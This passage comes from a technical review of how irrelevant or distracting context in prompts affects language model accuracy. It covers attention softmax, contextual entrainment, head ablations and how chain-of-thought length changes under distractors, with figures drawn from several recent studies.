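Human solvers would be a better check on what a reasonable reader does, but the original study didn't include any. In the nearest comparison, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) found that people reliably ignore irrelevant instructions. An instruction that doesn't fit the task is easier to recognise than an extra fact that does fit the problem, so this doesn't settle how people would treat small kiwis or donated loaves. Scoring could also matter, because the replication, like the original,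 took the last number in a response as its answer. A response of "39, or 34 without the broken pencils" would be marked wrong, although a teacher might consider it the best answer.

### How far the objection reaches

The objection is strongest for tests that insert extra clauses into a problem. The test problems in *DAGGER* contain 2.7 such distractors on average, which refer to people, objects and events already in the problem. *DAGGER* presents this as an advantage, because a model can't remove such distractors with a superficial filter. But the more closely a clause relates to the problem, the more likely a reader is to find a sensible use for it. *DAGGER* leaves the original text and solution unchanged, but that doesn't rule out such a use. The same doubt applies to Akimitsu's private economics passages.

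The objection is much weaker against GSM-DC, whose distractors are irrelevant by construction. The prompt also included a background section that spelled out the relevant dependencies. But Yang and colleagues' step and path scores penalise a model for calculating an extraneous quantity, even if it never uses the result. Someone who expects every sentence to matter might work out how many pencils Lena has and still give the right answer for Mara. This may be one reason final answers suffered less than the written steps.

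Hard negatives fall somewhere in between. Lena's pencils are clearly not Mara's, but some of the hard negatives in NoisyBench may be less clearly irrelevant. Lee and colleagues' filter removed 2.7% of the data, but it checked for helpful hints, not for text that makes a second answer reasonable. In the replication, GPT-5.5's audit for ambiguity rejected 88% of the statements. The two datasets are too different for a direct comparison, but a check for ambiguity can evidently remove far more than a check for hints. Until someone audits NoisyBench for ambiguity, it will be unclear how much of the harm from hard negatives comes from distraction.

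Ambiguity doesn't explain the harm from unrelated text. A page about a lighthouse is clearly irrelevant to a calculation about pencils, yet unrelated documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average on NoisyBench from 77.8 to 70.8. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) provides further evidence. It started with prompts of about 131,000 tokens and compared removing only hard distractors with removing only random ones. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount either way until the prompts were down to 47,000 tokens, which suggests that most of the gain came from shortening the prompt. Removing the hard distractors had a clear additional benefit only when almost none of them were left.

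## What inside the model lets irrelevant text affect the answer?

A page about a lighthouse can affect a calculation about pencils because a language model has no separate step that discards irrelevant text. The model computes each new token from all the tokens in the prompt. During training, it learns to give most irrelevant tokens little weight, but they remain part of the computation.

### How attention weighs the prompt

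A model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. It consists of many units called heads, which all do the same calculation with different learned numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads.

Suppose a model is solving Mara's problem and has just written "4 ×". It now needs the number of pencils in a box. A head works in four steps:

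1. It multiplies the vector of the latest token by a learned matrix. The result is a query, which roughly encodes what to look for.
2. It multiplies the vector of every token so far by two more matrices. This gives each token a key, to match against the query, and a value, which is the information the token can pass on.
3. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, eᵢ = q · kᵢ. A high score means a good match.
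4. It turns the scores into weights and adds up the values in proportion to them.

The last step uses the softmax function:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ/θ) / (exp(e₁/θ) + exp(e₂/θ) + … + exp(eₙ/θ)),

where αᵢ is the weight of token i and θ is a temperature, usually 1. The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every token the head can see gets some weight. The weights also add up to 1, so any weight on irrelevant tokens comes at the expense of the relevant ones.

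How much this matters depends on the scores. If one relevant token scores 5 and n distractor tokens all score 0, the relevant token's weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n), with e⁵ ≈ 148.

| Distractor tokens | Weight of the relevant token | Score it would need to keep a weight of 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 11.9 |

With 1,000 distractor tokens, each one has a weight of less than 0.001, but together they have 0.87.

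The same formula shows how one similar distractor could do as much harm as a lot of unrelated text. Suppose the prompt also mentions Lena's pencils, and the "10" in "10 in each" scores 4 because it matches the query nearly as well as Mara's "12". Since e⁴ is about 55, this token takes as much weight as about 55 tokens of lighthouse history. If the two numbers were the only tokens, the "12" would have a weight of 0.73 and the "10" a weight of 0.27.

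### What the example leaves out

Real models have many heads, and training can make a head's scores much further apart than 5. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, studied how far this can go. They proved that if all scores lie within a range δ, the spread, no token's weight can exceed

(1/n) · exp(δ/θ).

If δ is fixed, this limit falls towards zero as n grows. They also proved that δ cannot exceed a fixed value in a transformer (the standard design of language models) with a finite vocabulary. So with enough tokens, every head that attends to the whole input must spread its attention thinly.

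A small network with one attention head was trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head put nearly all its weight on the right item at these sizes, but as the sets grew, the weights became more equal. The heads of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, also spread their attention more widely when the model had to find the largest number in longer lists.

How soon this becomes a problem depends on the spread. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average spread was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, so the 5 in the example above is realistic for a typical head. At the end of such a file, a head with a spread of 5.69 can give any one token at most about 7% of its attention. But the largest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78. A head with that spread could still put over 99.9% of its attention on one token among 1,000, and it would take about 2.6 million other tokens to force that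 share below half.

Another simplification in the example is that a high attention weight always has a large effect. A head may give a high weight to a token whose value vector contributes almost nothing, and later layers may cancel what an earlier one added. Softmax explains how irrelevant text can enter the computation, but measuring how often this changes an answer requires experiments on whole models.

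### Length without distraction

Adding irrelevant text to a prompt also makes it longer, and the added length could hurt performance even if the model ignored the text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the two effects. They took short problems and put filler between the evidence and the question, at first using essays by the programmer Paul Graham. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start of the prompt, where models usually find it most easily.

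To test whether the model could still find everything it needed, the researchers asked it in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word. A single wrong token counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, as well as it did on the short versions, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

The gap was even larger in a very simple task, where the prompt gave the values of 50 variables and the model had to add three of them. At about 7,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy had fallen by 59% from a baseline of 96%, but its recitation score had fallen by only 8%.

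Du and colleagues then tried less distracting filler. Performance still fell when they replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example, the prompt contained 25,000 spaces and the equations x₁ = 100, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 46. The model correctly wrote that x₂ equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x₂.

Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, which the softmax calculation can't explain, because masked tokens get no weight. The only remaining difference from the short prompt was the distance between the evidence and the question. But accuracy also fell when the evidence came directly before the question, so distance isn't the whole explanation, and models seem to have more than one weakness with long inputs.

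Some models fall outside the paper's headline range of a 13.9% to 85% loss. With up to 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on the variable task and at most 8.5 points on school arithmetic. Gemini improved on the arithmetic, and on a programming test it lost 11.0 points with 7,500 spaces but only 1.8 with 30,000. Claude 3.5 has by far the largest loss in this comparison, but the paper prints identical figures for two of its four tests, so its results need checking.

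Llama-3.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 all date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. The effect may be much smaller in newer models. For example, the length control in *QMFOL* lowered Qwen3-32B's score by only one percentage point, but the prompts there were far shorter than 30,000 tokens.

### Words in the prompt become more likely

The content of irrelevant text can also affect the output directly. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that models assign a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt. They named this contextual entrainment. It can be measured as the change in a token's log-probability when a context c comes before the question q:

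Δ = log P(token | c, q) − log P(token | q).

Niu and colleagues put a short context in front of simple factual questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside. The context could be a related fact (bananas are white on the inside), an unrelated fact (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or a single random word, such as "Promotion". In all three cases, every model they tested, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1-8B, became more likely to answer with the word from the context.

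The meaning of the added text still mattered, as false statements raised the probability of their words more than true ones did. Related facts could also improve the answer. Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but adding a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia made "Spanish" more likely.

Without the context, these tokens typically had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The context could multiply that by 10 to 100, but a token that goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is still an unlikely answer. This may be why 10,000 tokens of made-up words hardly changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy.

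Entrainment also affects whole sentences. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models and measured how much a sentence's log-probability as a response changed when the sentence appeared in the prompt. In one test of six models, putting a sentence like "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo raised the sentence's log-probability by an average of 2.02 per token. On average, this made each token about e^2.02 ≈ 7.5 times as likely.

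How entrainment changes with model size is less clear. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured it in two older families of models with up to 13 billion parameters and fitted a power law, E = a · N^b, where N is the number of parameters. In one family, Cerebras-GPT, the exponent b was −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for random words. A model ten times larger would be about half as susceptible to false statements but about 1.6 times as susceptible to random words. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying from the context and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they learned in training, and that the second ability doesn't help with random words because they contain no claim to reject.

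Liu and Chu also found that entrainment by true statements declines with size, but only slightly, from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest on a set of opinion questions. For false statements, they found a slight increase with size, whereas Kukreja and colleagues found a decrease. The two studies used different models, and one measured whole sentences while the other measured single tokens, so it isn't clear which result would hold for current models.

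### Attention and uncertainty in a reasoning model

These entrainment experiments all measured immediate responses. Liu and Chu switched off Qwen3's thinking mode so that the chain of thought wouldn't interfere with their measurements. The closest evidence for reasoning models with thinking on comes from two analyses in NoisyBench.

Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple counting problems with misleading mathematics added, taken from Gema and colleagues. They measured how strongly the model attended to the distractor tokens as it generated its response. Strong attention to the distractors was far more common in responses with wrong answers than in those with correct ones.

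This doesn't show that attention to the distractors caused the errors. Once a model has started a calculation that uses an irrelevant probability, it has to attend to that number to copy it, so the attention could be a result of the mistake. The number of distractors could also produce both, since a problem with five distracting snippets has more distractor tokens to attend to than a problem with one and is harder for models to answer correctly. Lee and colleagues note that a model may also attend to a distractor to identify and disregard it.

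The second analysis measured uncertainty using entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Lee and colleagues added between zero and ten hard negatives to each question and found that the entropy of the output rose steadily. They interpret this as growing uncertainty and lower confidence.

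Some of the rise in the score could be due to response length, because distractors that resemble the question also tend to lengthen the chain of thought. The score uses the ten highest token entropies in each response. A longer response has more tokens, so its ten highest values will tend to be higher even if the model is no less certain at a typical token.

### Switching heads off

Changing something inside the model and observing the result gives better evidence of cause. Niu and colleagues did this for entrainment by attaching a switch to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the switches to lower the distracting word's score relative to the correct word's while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, the trained switches turned off 36 heads.

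Turning off these 36 heads lowered the distracting word's average rank among all possible next tokens from 37.5 to 1,289.6, not far from its rank of 1,756.7 when the prompt had no distracting context. The model still answered other factual questions and did arithmetic and translation almost as well as before. So these heads cause much of the entrainment. But the correct word ranked first on average whether they were on or off, so they didn't cause any wrong answers in this test.

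Liu and Chu measured the effect on accuracy. They searched for the relevant heads separately for 16 kinds of fact and kept those found in at least half of the searches. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of the total. They switched off the shared heads and, as a control, random sets of the same size. The table shows averages for six models, three with instruction tuning (training to follow requests) and three without.

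| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without the added statement | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Shared across kinds of fact | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Specific to one kind of fact | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

Removing any 2% to 4% of the heads disturbs a model, but removing the shared heads reduced entrainment and improved accuracy with the added statement, while removing random heads did not.

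The statement lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, and switching off the shared heads recovered only 3.8 of them. Switching off the more specific sets almost eliminated entrainment but helped accuracy even less, probably because it also damaged the model in other ways, as the third column suggests. Entrainment therefore seems to be only one of several reasons the statement lowered accuracy.

The models behind this average differed widely. Gemma-2-9B without instruction tuning fell from 61.5% to 7.8% with the added statement, and switching heads off hardly helped. The instruction-tuned Llama fell only from 82.8% to 77.7%, and switching heads off brought it back to 82.2%. In the kind of model people actually use, the loss may be small and mostly due to these heads.

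None of these experiments involved a reasoning model with its thinking on or a problem that needs several steps. They show that particular heads can cause irrelevant words to affect an answer, but not how much of the harm on NoisyBench those heads cause.

### When the distractor enters the chain of thought

A model that answers immediately processes the distractor only as part of the prompt. A reasoning model may also write about the distractor, and whatever it writes becomes context for every later step. If it calculates that Lena has 6 × 10 − 14 = 46 pencils left, it adds 46 to the context, a number that wasn't in the prompt. Entrainment then makes 46 more likely as an answer, and 46 is also written as a finished result.

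Repetition in the chain of thought could make this worse or better, depending on what the model repeats. In the softmax example, Lena's "10" had a weight of 0.27 and Mara's "12" had a weight of 0.73. If the chain of thought repeats the "10" four times and each copy scores the same as the original, the weight of the "12" falls to 0.35. If it repeats the "12" four times instead, the original and its copies have a combined weight of 0.93.

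Agentic workflows often made errors worse on NoisyBench. Lee and colleagues say one reason is that a partial hypothesis based on a distractor reappears in later planning steps.

A long chain also puts more text between the question and the current step. Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*, tested whether this matters by changing the model's attention. With their method, ATAR, the model alternates between writing a step of a plan and carrying it out. While the model carries out a step, ATAR increases the model's attention to the original question and to that step, with a larger increase when the model is less confident.

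They tried this on six models without reasoning training and six benchmarks. Accuracy was between 0.3 and 15.4 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting in all 36 combinations. Separate tests of the components indicated that the change in attention, and not just the planning, contributed significantly. This is evidence that too little attention to the question causes errors. However, the researchers added no distractors, so the only text competing with the question was the rest of the prompt and the model's own output.

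The most direct comparison of models with and without reasoning training uses images. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Its benchmark, Distract-Bench, contains 506 questions about charts, diagrams, photographs and other images. An image generator added something true but irrelevant to each picture, and people checked that the correct answer hadn't changed.

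Six of the models are reasoning versions of another model in the test. Each lost more accuracy than the model it came from, and five mentioned the distractor more often.

| Model | Fall in accuracy, in points | Responses that mention the distractor | Wrong responses that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no reasoning training | 6.3 | 19.0% | 33.8% |
| R1-OneVision | 10.7 | 25.1% | 39.3% |
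| MM-Eureka | 9.7 | 21.9% | 35.2% |
| MMR1 | 8.1 | 31.4% | 44.0% |
| Vision-R1 | 11.1 | 19.0% | 32.6% |
| OpenVLThinker | 12.8 | 26.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no reasoning training | 1.2 | 37.5% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 4.0 | 38.9% | 67.7% |

The reasoning models weren't more fragile in general. When Sun and colleagues degraded the same 506 images with blur, noise and similar effects, the reasoning models kept slightly more of their original accuracy on average than the models they came from. They kept 5 percentage points less with the irrelevant additions.

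Sun and colleagues conclude that distractors often enter the reasoning, where the model treats them as evidence and carries them forward to a wrong answer. They also report that "harmful" mentions of distractors, meaning those in responses with a wrong answer, were more common in all six reasoning models. But the rate of harmful mentions also rises when a model makes more mistakes, even if the model is no more likely to mention the distractor when it is wrong. For example, Vision-R1's rate was 11.1%, compared with 8.9% for the model it came from, but its wrong responses mentioned the distractor slightly less often.

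Reasoning models also tend to write more, which gives them more opportunities to mention anything in the picture. Mentioning a distractor doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking mentioned it in 32.2% of its correct responses and 67.7% of its wrong ones. The gap was much smaller for the version without reasoning training, which mentioned it in 35.0% of correct responses and 50.6% of wrong ones. This fits the idea that a distractor is more harmful once it is in a long chain of thought, but it is only a correlation.

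Irrelevant context can harm a reasoning model by re-entering through its chain of thought. It may also suppress the self-verification that would have caught a mistake, or make a problem look so familiar that the model applies a memorised solution.

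## Does irrelevant context make a model think more or less?

Two studies from 2026 found seemingly opposite effects of irrelevant context on the length of a chain of thought. On NoisyBench, models wrote longer chains when the distractor was more similar to the question. In *Reasoning Shift*, models usually wrote shorter chains, by up to 74%, when the prompt contained unrelated text, an earlier chat turn or a second problem. Accuracy tended to fall in both studies.

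### Similar distractors and longer chains

To measure similarity, Lee and colleagues used a sentence encoder, a model that turns texts into vectors and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. They compared the vector u of each question with the vector v of its distractor using the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers sorted the pairs of questions and distractors into five bins, from least to most similar, and calculated the average accuracy and number of reasoning tokens in each. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the chains of thought grew longer.

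Lee and colleagues suggest that the model checks whether distractors are relevant and mistakes similar ones for useful information. In the pencil problem, a model can dismiss a page about a lighthouse in a few words. It might need several sentences for the note about Lena's pencils, because it has to work out that Lena's boxes are separate from Mara's and that the friend who got 14 pencils wasn't Mara.

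The amount of added text doesn't seem to explain the longer chains, because output length had a weak negative correlation with distractor length.

A weakness of this analysis is that the bins mix unrelated documents, old chats and hard negatives. Hard negatives are designed to resemble the questions, so they probably fill most of the upper bins. If so, something about hard negatives other than their similarity could be lengthening the chains. A rise in chain length with similarity among hard negatives alone would be better evidence that similarity is responsible.

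In a separate comparison, Lee and colleagues gave models the same questions with and without a hard negative, and the models used more tokens with it. They didn't report this comparison for unrelated documents or old chats, so NoisyBench doesn't show whether those make a chain of thought longer or shorter than a clean prompt does.

Some of the reasoning chains that Lee and colleagues published suggest that irrelevant context may make a model think less. One question mentions a lawyer and a bartender and asks who did very well in high school, but the text doesn't include that information. Without a distractor, the model went through the options at length and correctly chose "Cannot answer". With unrelated documents in the prompt, it wrote a few lines, relied on a stereotype and chose the lawyer. In another example, the hard negative contained stories about the two parents in the question,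 and the model compared these stories in detail before answering wrongly. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common either pattern is.

### Unrelated text and shorter chains

*Reasoning Shift* compared a clean prompt with three others:

- **Long input:** 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays came before the problem.
- **Multi-turn:** the model had already answered a different problem in the same chat.
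- **Subtask:** the prompt contained two independent problems, and the model had to solve both. The researchers divided the reasoning tokens by two to get the average per problem.

The researchers put the lines "Old data:" and "Old data ends." around the plays so that the model would immediately recognise the text as irrelevant and not spend tokens looking for a use for it.

The experiments tested five models on GPQA-Diamond's science questions and on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 short-answer, olympiad-level mathematics problems. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens on IMOAnswerBench, with accuracy in brackets.

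| Model | Clean | Long input | Multi-turn | Subtask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 (73.8%) | 11,876 (64.0%) | 19,831 (69.3%) | 17,408 (64.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 (74.5%) | 16,415 (67.8%) | 17,404 (67.0%) | 20,165 (62.4%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 (72.7%) | 6,252 (67.0%) | 7,530 (71.0%) | 5,635 (52.8%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 (82.8%) | 19,879 (80.3%) | 21,693 (82.5%) | 13,653 (67.0%) |
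| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 (74.8%) | 23,380 (70.8%) | 30,421 (72.8%) | 19,630 (65.0%) |

With Shakespeare in the prompt, all five models wrote shorter chains, by between 14% and 51%. In the multi-turn condition, Gemini's chains were only 6% shorter, and Kimi K2 Thinking's were slightly longer, at 30,421 tokens instead of 29,615. These two results are exceptions to the paper's statement that every model wrote much shorter chains in every condition.

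The 74% reduction comes from Gemini on GPQA-Diamond, where an earlier problem in the same chat cut its average chain from 12,927 tokens to 3,334 but barely changed its accuracy (89.6% to 88.7%). On the same questions, adding Shakespeare's plays to the context shortened gpt-oss-120b's chains by 66%, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. The reduction in chain length is therefore a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy.

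The subtask condition is the hardest to interpret. The second problem is irrelevant to the first, but the model has to solve both, so it may just divide its effort between them. The long-input and multi-turn conditions are better tests of irrelevant context because they give the model no more work than a clean prompt does.

On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, even a few hundred tokens of unrelated text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's chains of thought by 18%, and longer texts shortened them by about half. Adding more turns to the chat history also gradually shortened them.

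The effect was much larger when the model was reasoning at length. In one test on MATH-500, adding Shakespeare's plays to the prompt shortened Qwen3.5-27B's chains by 53%, but with thinking switched off its responses shrank by only 19%. The researchers also tested several versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from different stages of training. The version without long reasoning wrote more when the prompt contained the plays, while all three reasoning versions wrote less. One of these, whose output fell from 2,671 tokens to 1,908, had learnt to reason only by imitating example chains, so the effect doesn't require reinforcement learning.

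### What the model leaves out

The researchers next looked at which part of the chain became shorter. In each chain they found the first candidate answer, which is the first possible solution the model states. In Mara's problem, this would be the first time it writes that she has 39 pencils left. The rest of the chain is mostly checking, such as repeating the multiplication or trying another method.

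The table compares MATH-500 chains under a clean prompt and under long input. The right-hand column is calculated from the paper's figures for the whole chain and for the position of the first candidate answer.

| Model | Tokens up to the first candidate answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 → 698 (−12.4%) | 2,624 → 1,677 (−36.1%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 → 516 (−10.1%) | 4,115 → 2,029 (−50.7%) |
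| Gemma 4 31B | 656 → 638 (−2.7%) | 1,273 → 589 (−53.7%) |

With long input, all three models took almost as long to reach a first answer as they did with a clean prompt, but then did much less checking. For Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the reduction in tokens came after the first candidate answer. After stating a final answer, this model ended its chain of thought immediately 68% of the time with long input, compared with 57% with a clean prompt.

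The researchers read Qwen3-32B's chains and found no sign that the plays had confused it. A few chains mentioned the plays briefly. One raised the possibility that a problem came from *Coriolanus*, then concluded that it was just a mathematics problem and continued.

The plays might shorten checking indirectly, by leading the model to write a more confident solution. It would then stop sooner because of what it had written, not because the plays were still in the prompt. To separate these explanations, the researchers took chains that Qwen3-32B had written with irrelevant context, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. They varied only the amount of Shakespeare in the prompt.

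| In the new 64 tokens | No added text | 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain ends | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| "But" appears | 46% | 38% | 20% |
| "Maybe" appears | 23% | 17% | 9% |
| "Alternatively" appears | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| "Wait" appears | 11% | 10% | 5% |

The model was more than twice as likely to stop reasoning when the prompt contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Words that often introduce a check became less common, partly because they can't appear after the chain ends. The chain was the same in all three conditions, so the text in the prompt must have caused the difference.

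The effect was less consistent in other models. When Gemma 4 31B continued chains it had written with a clean prompt, 35.0% ended when the prompt had no added text and 35.5% when it included Shakespeare. An earlier chat turn raised the share to 56.8%. Yet the plays had cut Gemma's checking by more than half in full-length chains, so they presumably affect this model before the last 64 tokens. For Qwen3.5-27B, long input raised the share that ended from 12.2% to 14.8% for chains it had written with a clean prompt, and from 3.1% to 11.0% for chains it had written with the plays.

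In a similar test, irrelevant text made Qwen3-32B report more confidence in the same partial solutions. The researchers again removed the last 64 tokens of a chain, then inserted a request for the model to rate its partial solution on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For chains written with a clean prompt, it chose "Almost certain" 62.0% of the time when the prompt stayed clean and 90.4% of the time when they added 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. For chains written with the plays, the share rose from 41.2% to 85.4%.

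This difference is smaller than it looks, because the model nearly always chose 98 or 99 on a scale from 0 to 99. The share of 99s for chains written with a clean prompt rose only from 85.9% to 90.4%. A more confident model might plausibly check its answer less, but the test doesn't show that the higher confidence caused the earlier stopping, since the same text could have caused both.

### Where less checking costs accuracy

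Less checking does little harm if the model's first answer is correct. A model that stops as soon as it has found Mara's 39 pencils uses fewer tokens and still gets the right answer. On a hard problem, the first answer is more likely to be wrong, and a model that stops there can't correct it.

*Reasoning Shift* provides some evidence for this. The researchers ran 30 problems from IMOAnswerBench 50 times each with a clean prompt and 50 times each with long input. For each model, they grouped the problems as easy, medium or hard by how often the model solved them with a clean prompt. With long input, the accuracy of both gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B fell mostly on the medium and hard problems.

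This is a fairly small test, with only 30 problems and two models. It also doesn't prove that the missing checks caused the errors, since the plays could have made the reasoning worse in other ways. But forcing two models to check again recovered some of the lost accuracy, so the missing checks probably contributed to the errors.

### Distractors in pictures

Irrelevant material can also lower accuracy without changing the length of the chain of thought much. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two kinds of task. One was to classify the main object in a photograph into one of nine categories, such as fish, dog or vehicle. The other was to solve mathematics problems with diagrams. They added up to four irrelevant objects or figures to each picture and checked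 that the correct answer stayed the same.

They sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length, as Gema and colleagues had done. The added objects lowered accuracy at every rank, but the chains stayed about the same length. Words or handwritten formulas inside the picture had much the same effect. When the researchers instead added plausible but irrelevant sentences to the text of the mathematics problems, the chains grew longer and accuracy fell.

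Bae and colleagues conclude that a distractor's effect on chain length depends largely on whether it is an image or text. But their distractors also differed in how relevant they seemed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the irrelevant sentences for each problem, with instructions to make them seem relevant and blend into the question. The handwritten formulas came from existing collections and had no particular connection to the problem. The sentences may have lengthened the chains because they seemed to belong to the problem, not because they were text. Putting the same sentences in the picture would have been a cleaner test.

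A chain can also change a lot without becoming longer. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly identified a ray as a fish. After the researchers added a tyre to the picture, the model misidentified the ray as a sea slug, described the tyre as more prominent and answered "Vehicle". Across the photographs, the number of visual details in this model's chains stayed roughly constant as the researchers added distractors, but more of those details concerned the distractors. Accuracy was above 97% when less than a fifth of the details concerned distractors, and close to zero when more than half did.

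Part of that relationship is automatic, because the count includes category names. A chain that ends in "Vehicle" will usually contain the word "vehicle", which counts as a detail about the tyre. However, accuracy improved when Bae and colleagues prevented the final answer from attending to the distractor details in the chain, so those details did influence the model's answers.

### A possible reconciliation

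NoisyBench and *Reasoning Shift* don't directly contradict each other. NoisyBench shows that hard negatives lengthen chains compared with a clean prompt, and *Reasoning Shift* didn't test hard negatives. A possible explanation for both results is that irrelevant text lengthens the chain when it looks useful, because the model examines it, and shortens the chain when it is plainly useless, because the model does less checking. Neither study tested this.

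Both effects could also occur at once. Qwen3-32B's average chain on MATH-500 fell from 3,421 tokens to 2,375 with Shakespeare in the prompt. Suppose a hard negative suppressed checking just as much, but the model also used 1,500 tokens to examine it. The chain would have 3,875 tokens, 13% more than with a clean prompt, even though the model had done over a third less checking.

It is less obvious why irrelevant text would make a model check its work less. *Reasoning Shift* suggests that the habit of checking may not carry over well to prompts unlike those in training. Fine-tuning a model on prompts with irrelevant text restored most of its chain-of-thought length, which supports this explanation. The paper also raises the possibility of a more general weakness in how models process long inputs.

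One result from *Reasoning Shift* counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. The researchers replaced Shakespeare with lemmas (small proven results used in larger proofs) from olympiad mathematics, the same subject as the problems. But gpt-oss-120b's chains became even shorter, falling from 11,876 tokens to 11,055, and Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 16,415 to 15,465. Accuracy was about the same with either text.

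So text on the right subject doesn't always lengthen a chain of thought. The hypothesis could still be right if the text has to seem to be about the particular problem, as the text about Lena's pencils does and a general lemma doesn't. The "Old data" label may also matter. If the researchers kept it around the lemmas, it would have signaled to the model that they weren't needed. The two studies also used distractors of very different lengths, which could explain some of the difference.

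An experiment could separate these explanations, starting with gpt-oss-120b and GPQA-Diamond, which both studies used. Each question would appear alone and with each of three added texts of equal length: Shakespeare, general science on the same subject, and a hard negative. Each added text would appear both with and without the "Old data" label. The researchers would sample many chains per question and separately count the tokens about the added text, the other tokens up to the first candidate answer, and the other tokens after it.

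If the hypothesis is right, unlabelled hard negatives should make the model write many more tokens about the distractor, while Shakespeare should mainly reduce the tokens it writes after the first candidate answer. The label should shorten the chains with hard negatives but make little difference to those with Shakespeare, which is already easy to identify as useless. If hard negatives shorten the chains as much as Shakespeare does when the texts are equally long, the hypothesis is wrong.

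## Does longer thinking make distraction worse?

A distractor can lower accuracy and lengthen the chain of thought without the extra length contributing to the errors. Someone choosing an effort level needs to know how the length itself affects accuracy. When the prompt contains irrelevant text, more thinking might help the model ignore it, or might give the model more chances to make mistakes.

The main study of this question is Gema and colleagues' paper with the fruit-counting problem. They tested nine models from the first half of 2025 for inverse scaling, which here means that accuracy falls as the number of reasoning tokens grows. They found it on several tasks, though rarely in every model.

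### Counting to two

The counting test has 2,500 problems with mathematical distractors and 2,500 with Python code. In one problem, you have a board game and a video game, and the question is how many games you have. The distractors are a 13% probability that the games are imported, a 61% probability about who gave them to you, and a friend's opinion that you are unlikely to have more than 38 games and that the number is probably divisible by 2.

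With thinking off, Claude Opus 4 wrote a few lines and answered 2. With a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, it reached 2 more than once in its chain of thought but kept returning to the percentages. It then answered 26, because 26 is 13 × 2, even, and less than 38.

The answer 26 is a mistake because no sensible reading of the question gives it, though a cooperative reader might wonder why the friend is estimating a number that is plainly two. Gema and colleagues found that in other chains, too, the models considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors. They also noticed that the models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, and they point out that this habit may be desirable in general.

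In the controlled setup, the prompt included an instruction in capitals to use the whole token budget. The OpenAI models used their built-in low, medium and high settings. The natural setup had no budget and ranked five responses by length. The table shows how accuracy changed with longer thinking when the distractors were mathematical.

| Model | Controlled setup | Natural setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Fell | Fell |
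| o3-mini and o3 | Stayed near 100% | Stayed near 100%, with a slight fall for o3 |
| o4-mini | Rose with several distractors | Fell with several distractors |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rose at first, then levelled off | Fell with several distractors |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | Fell the most |

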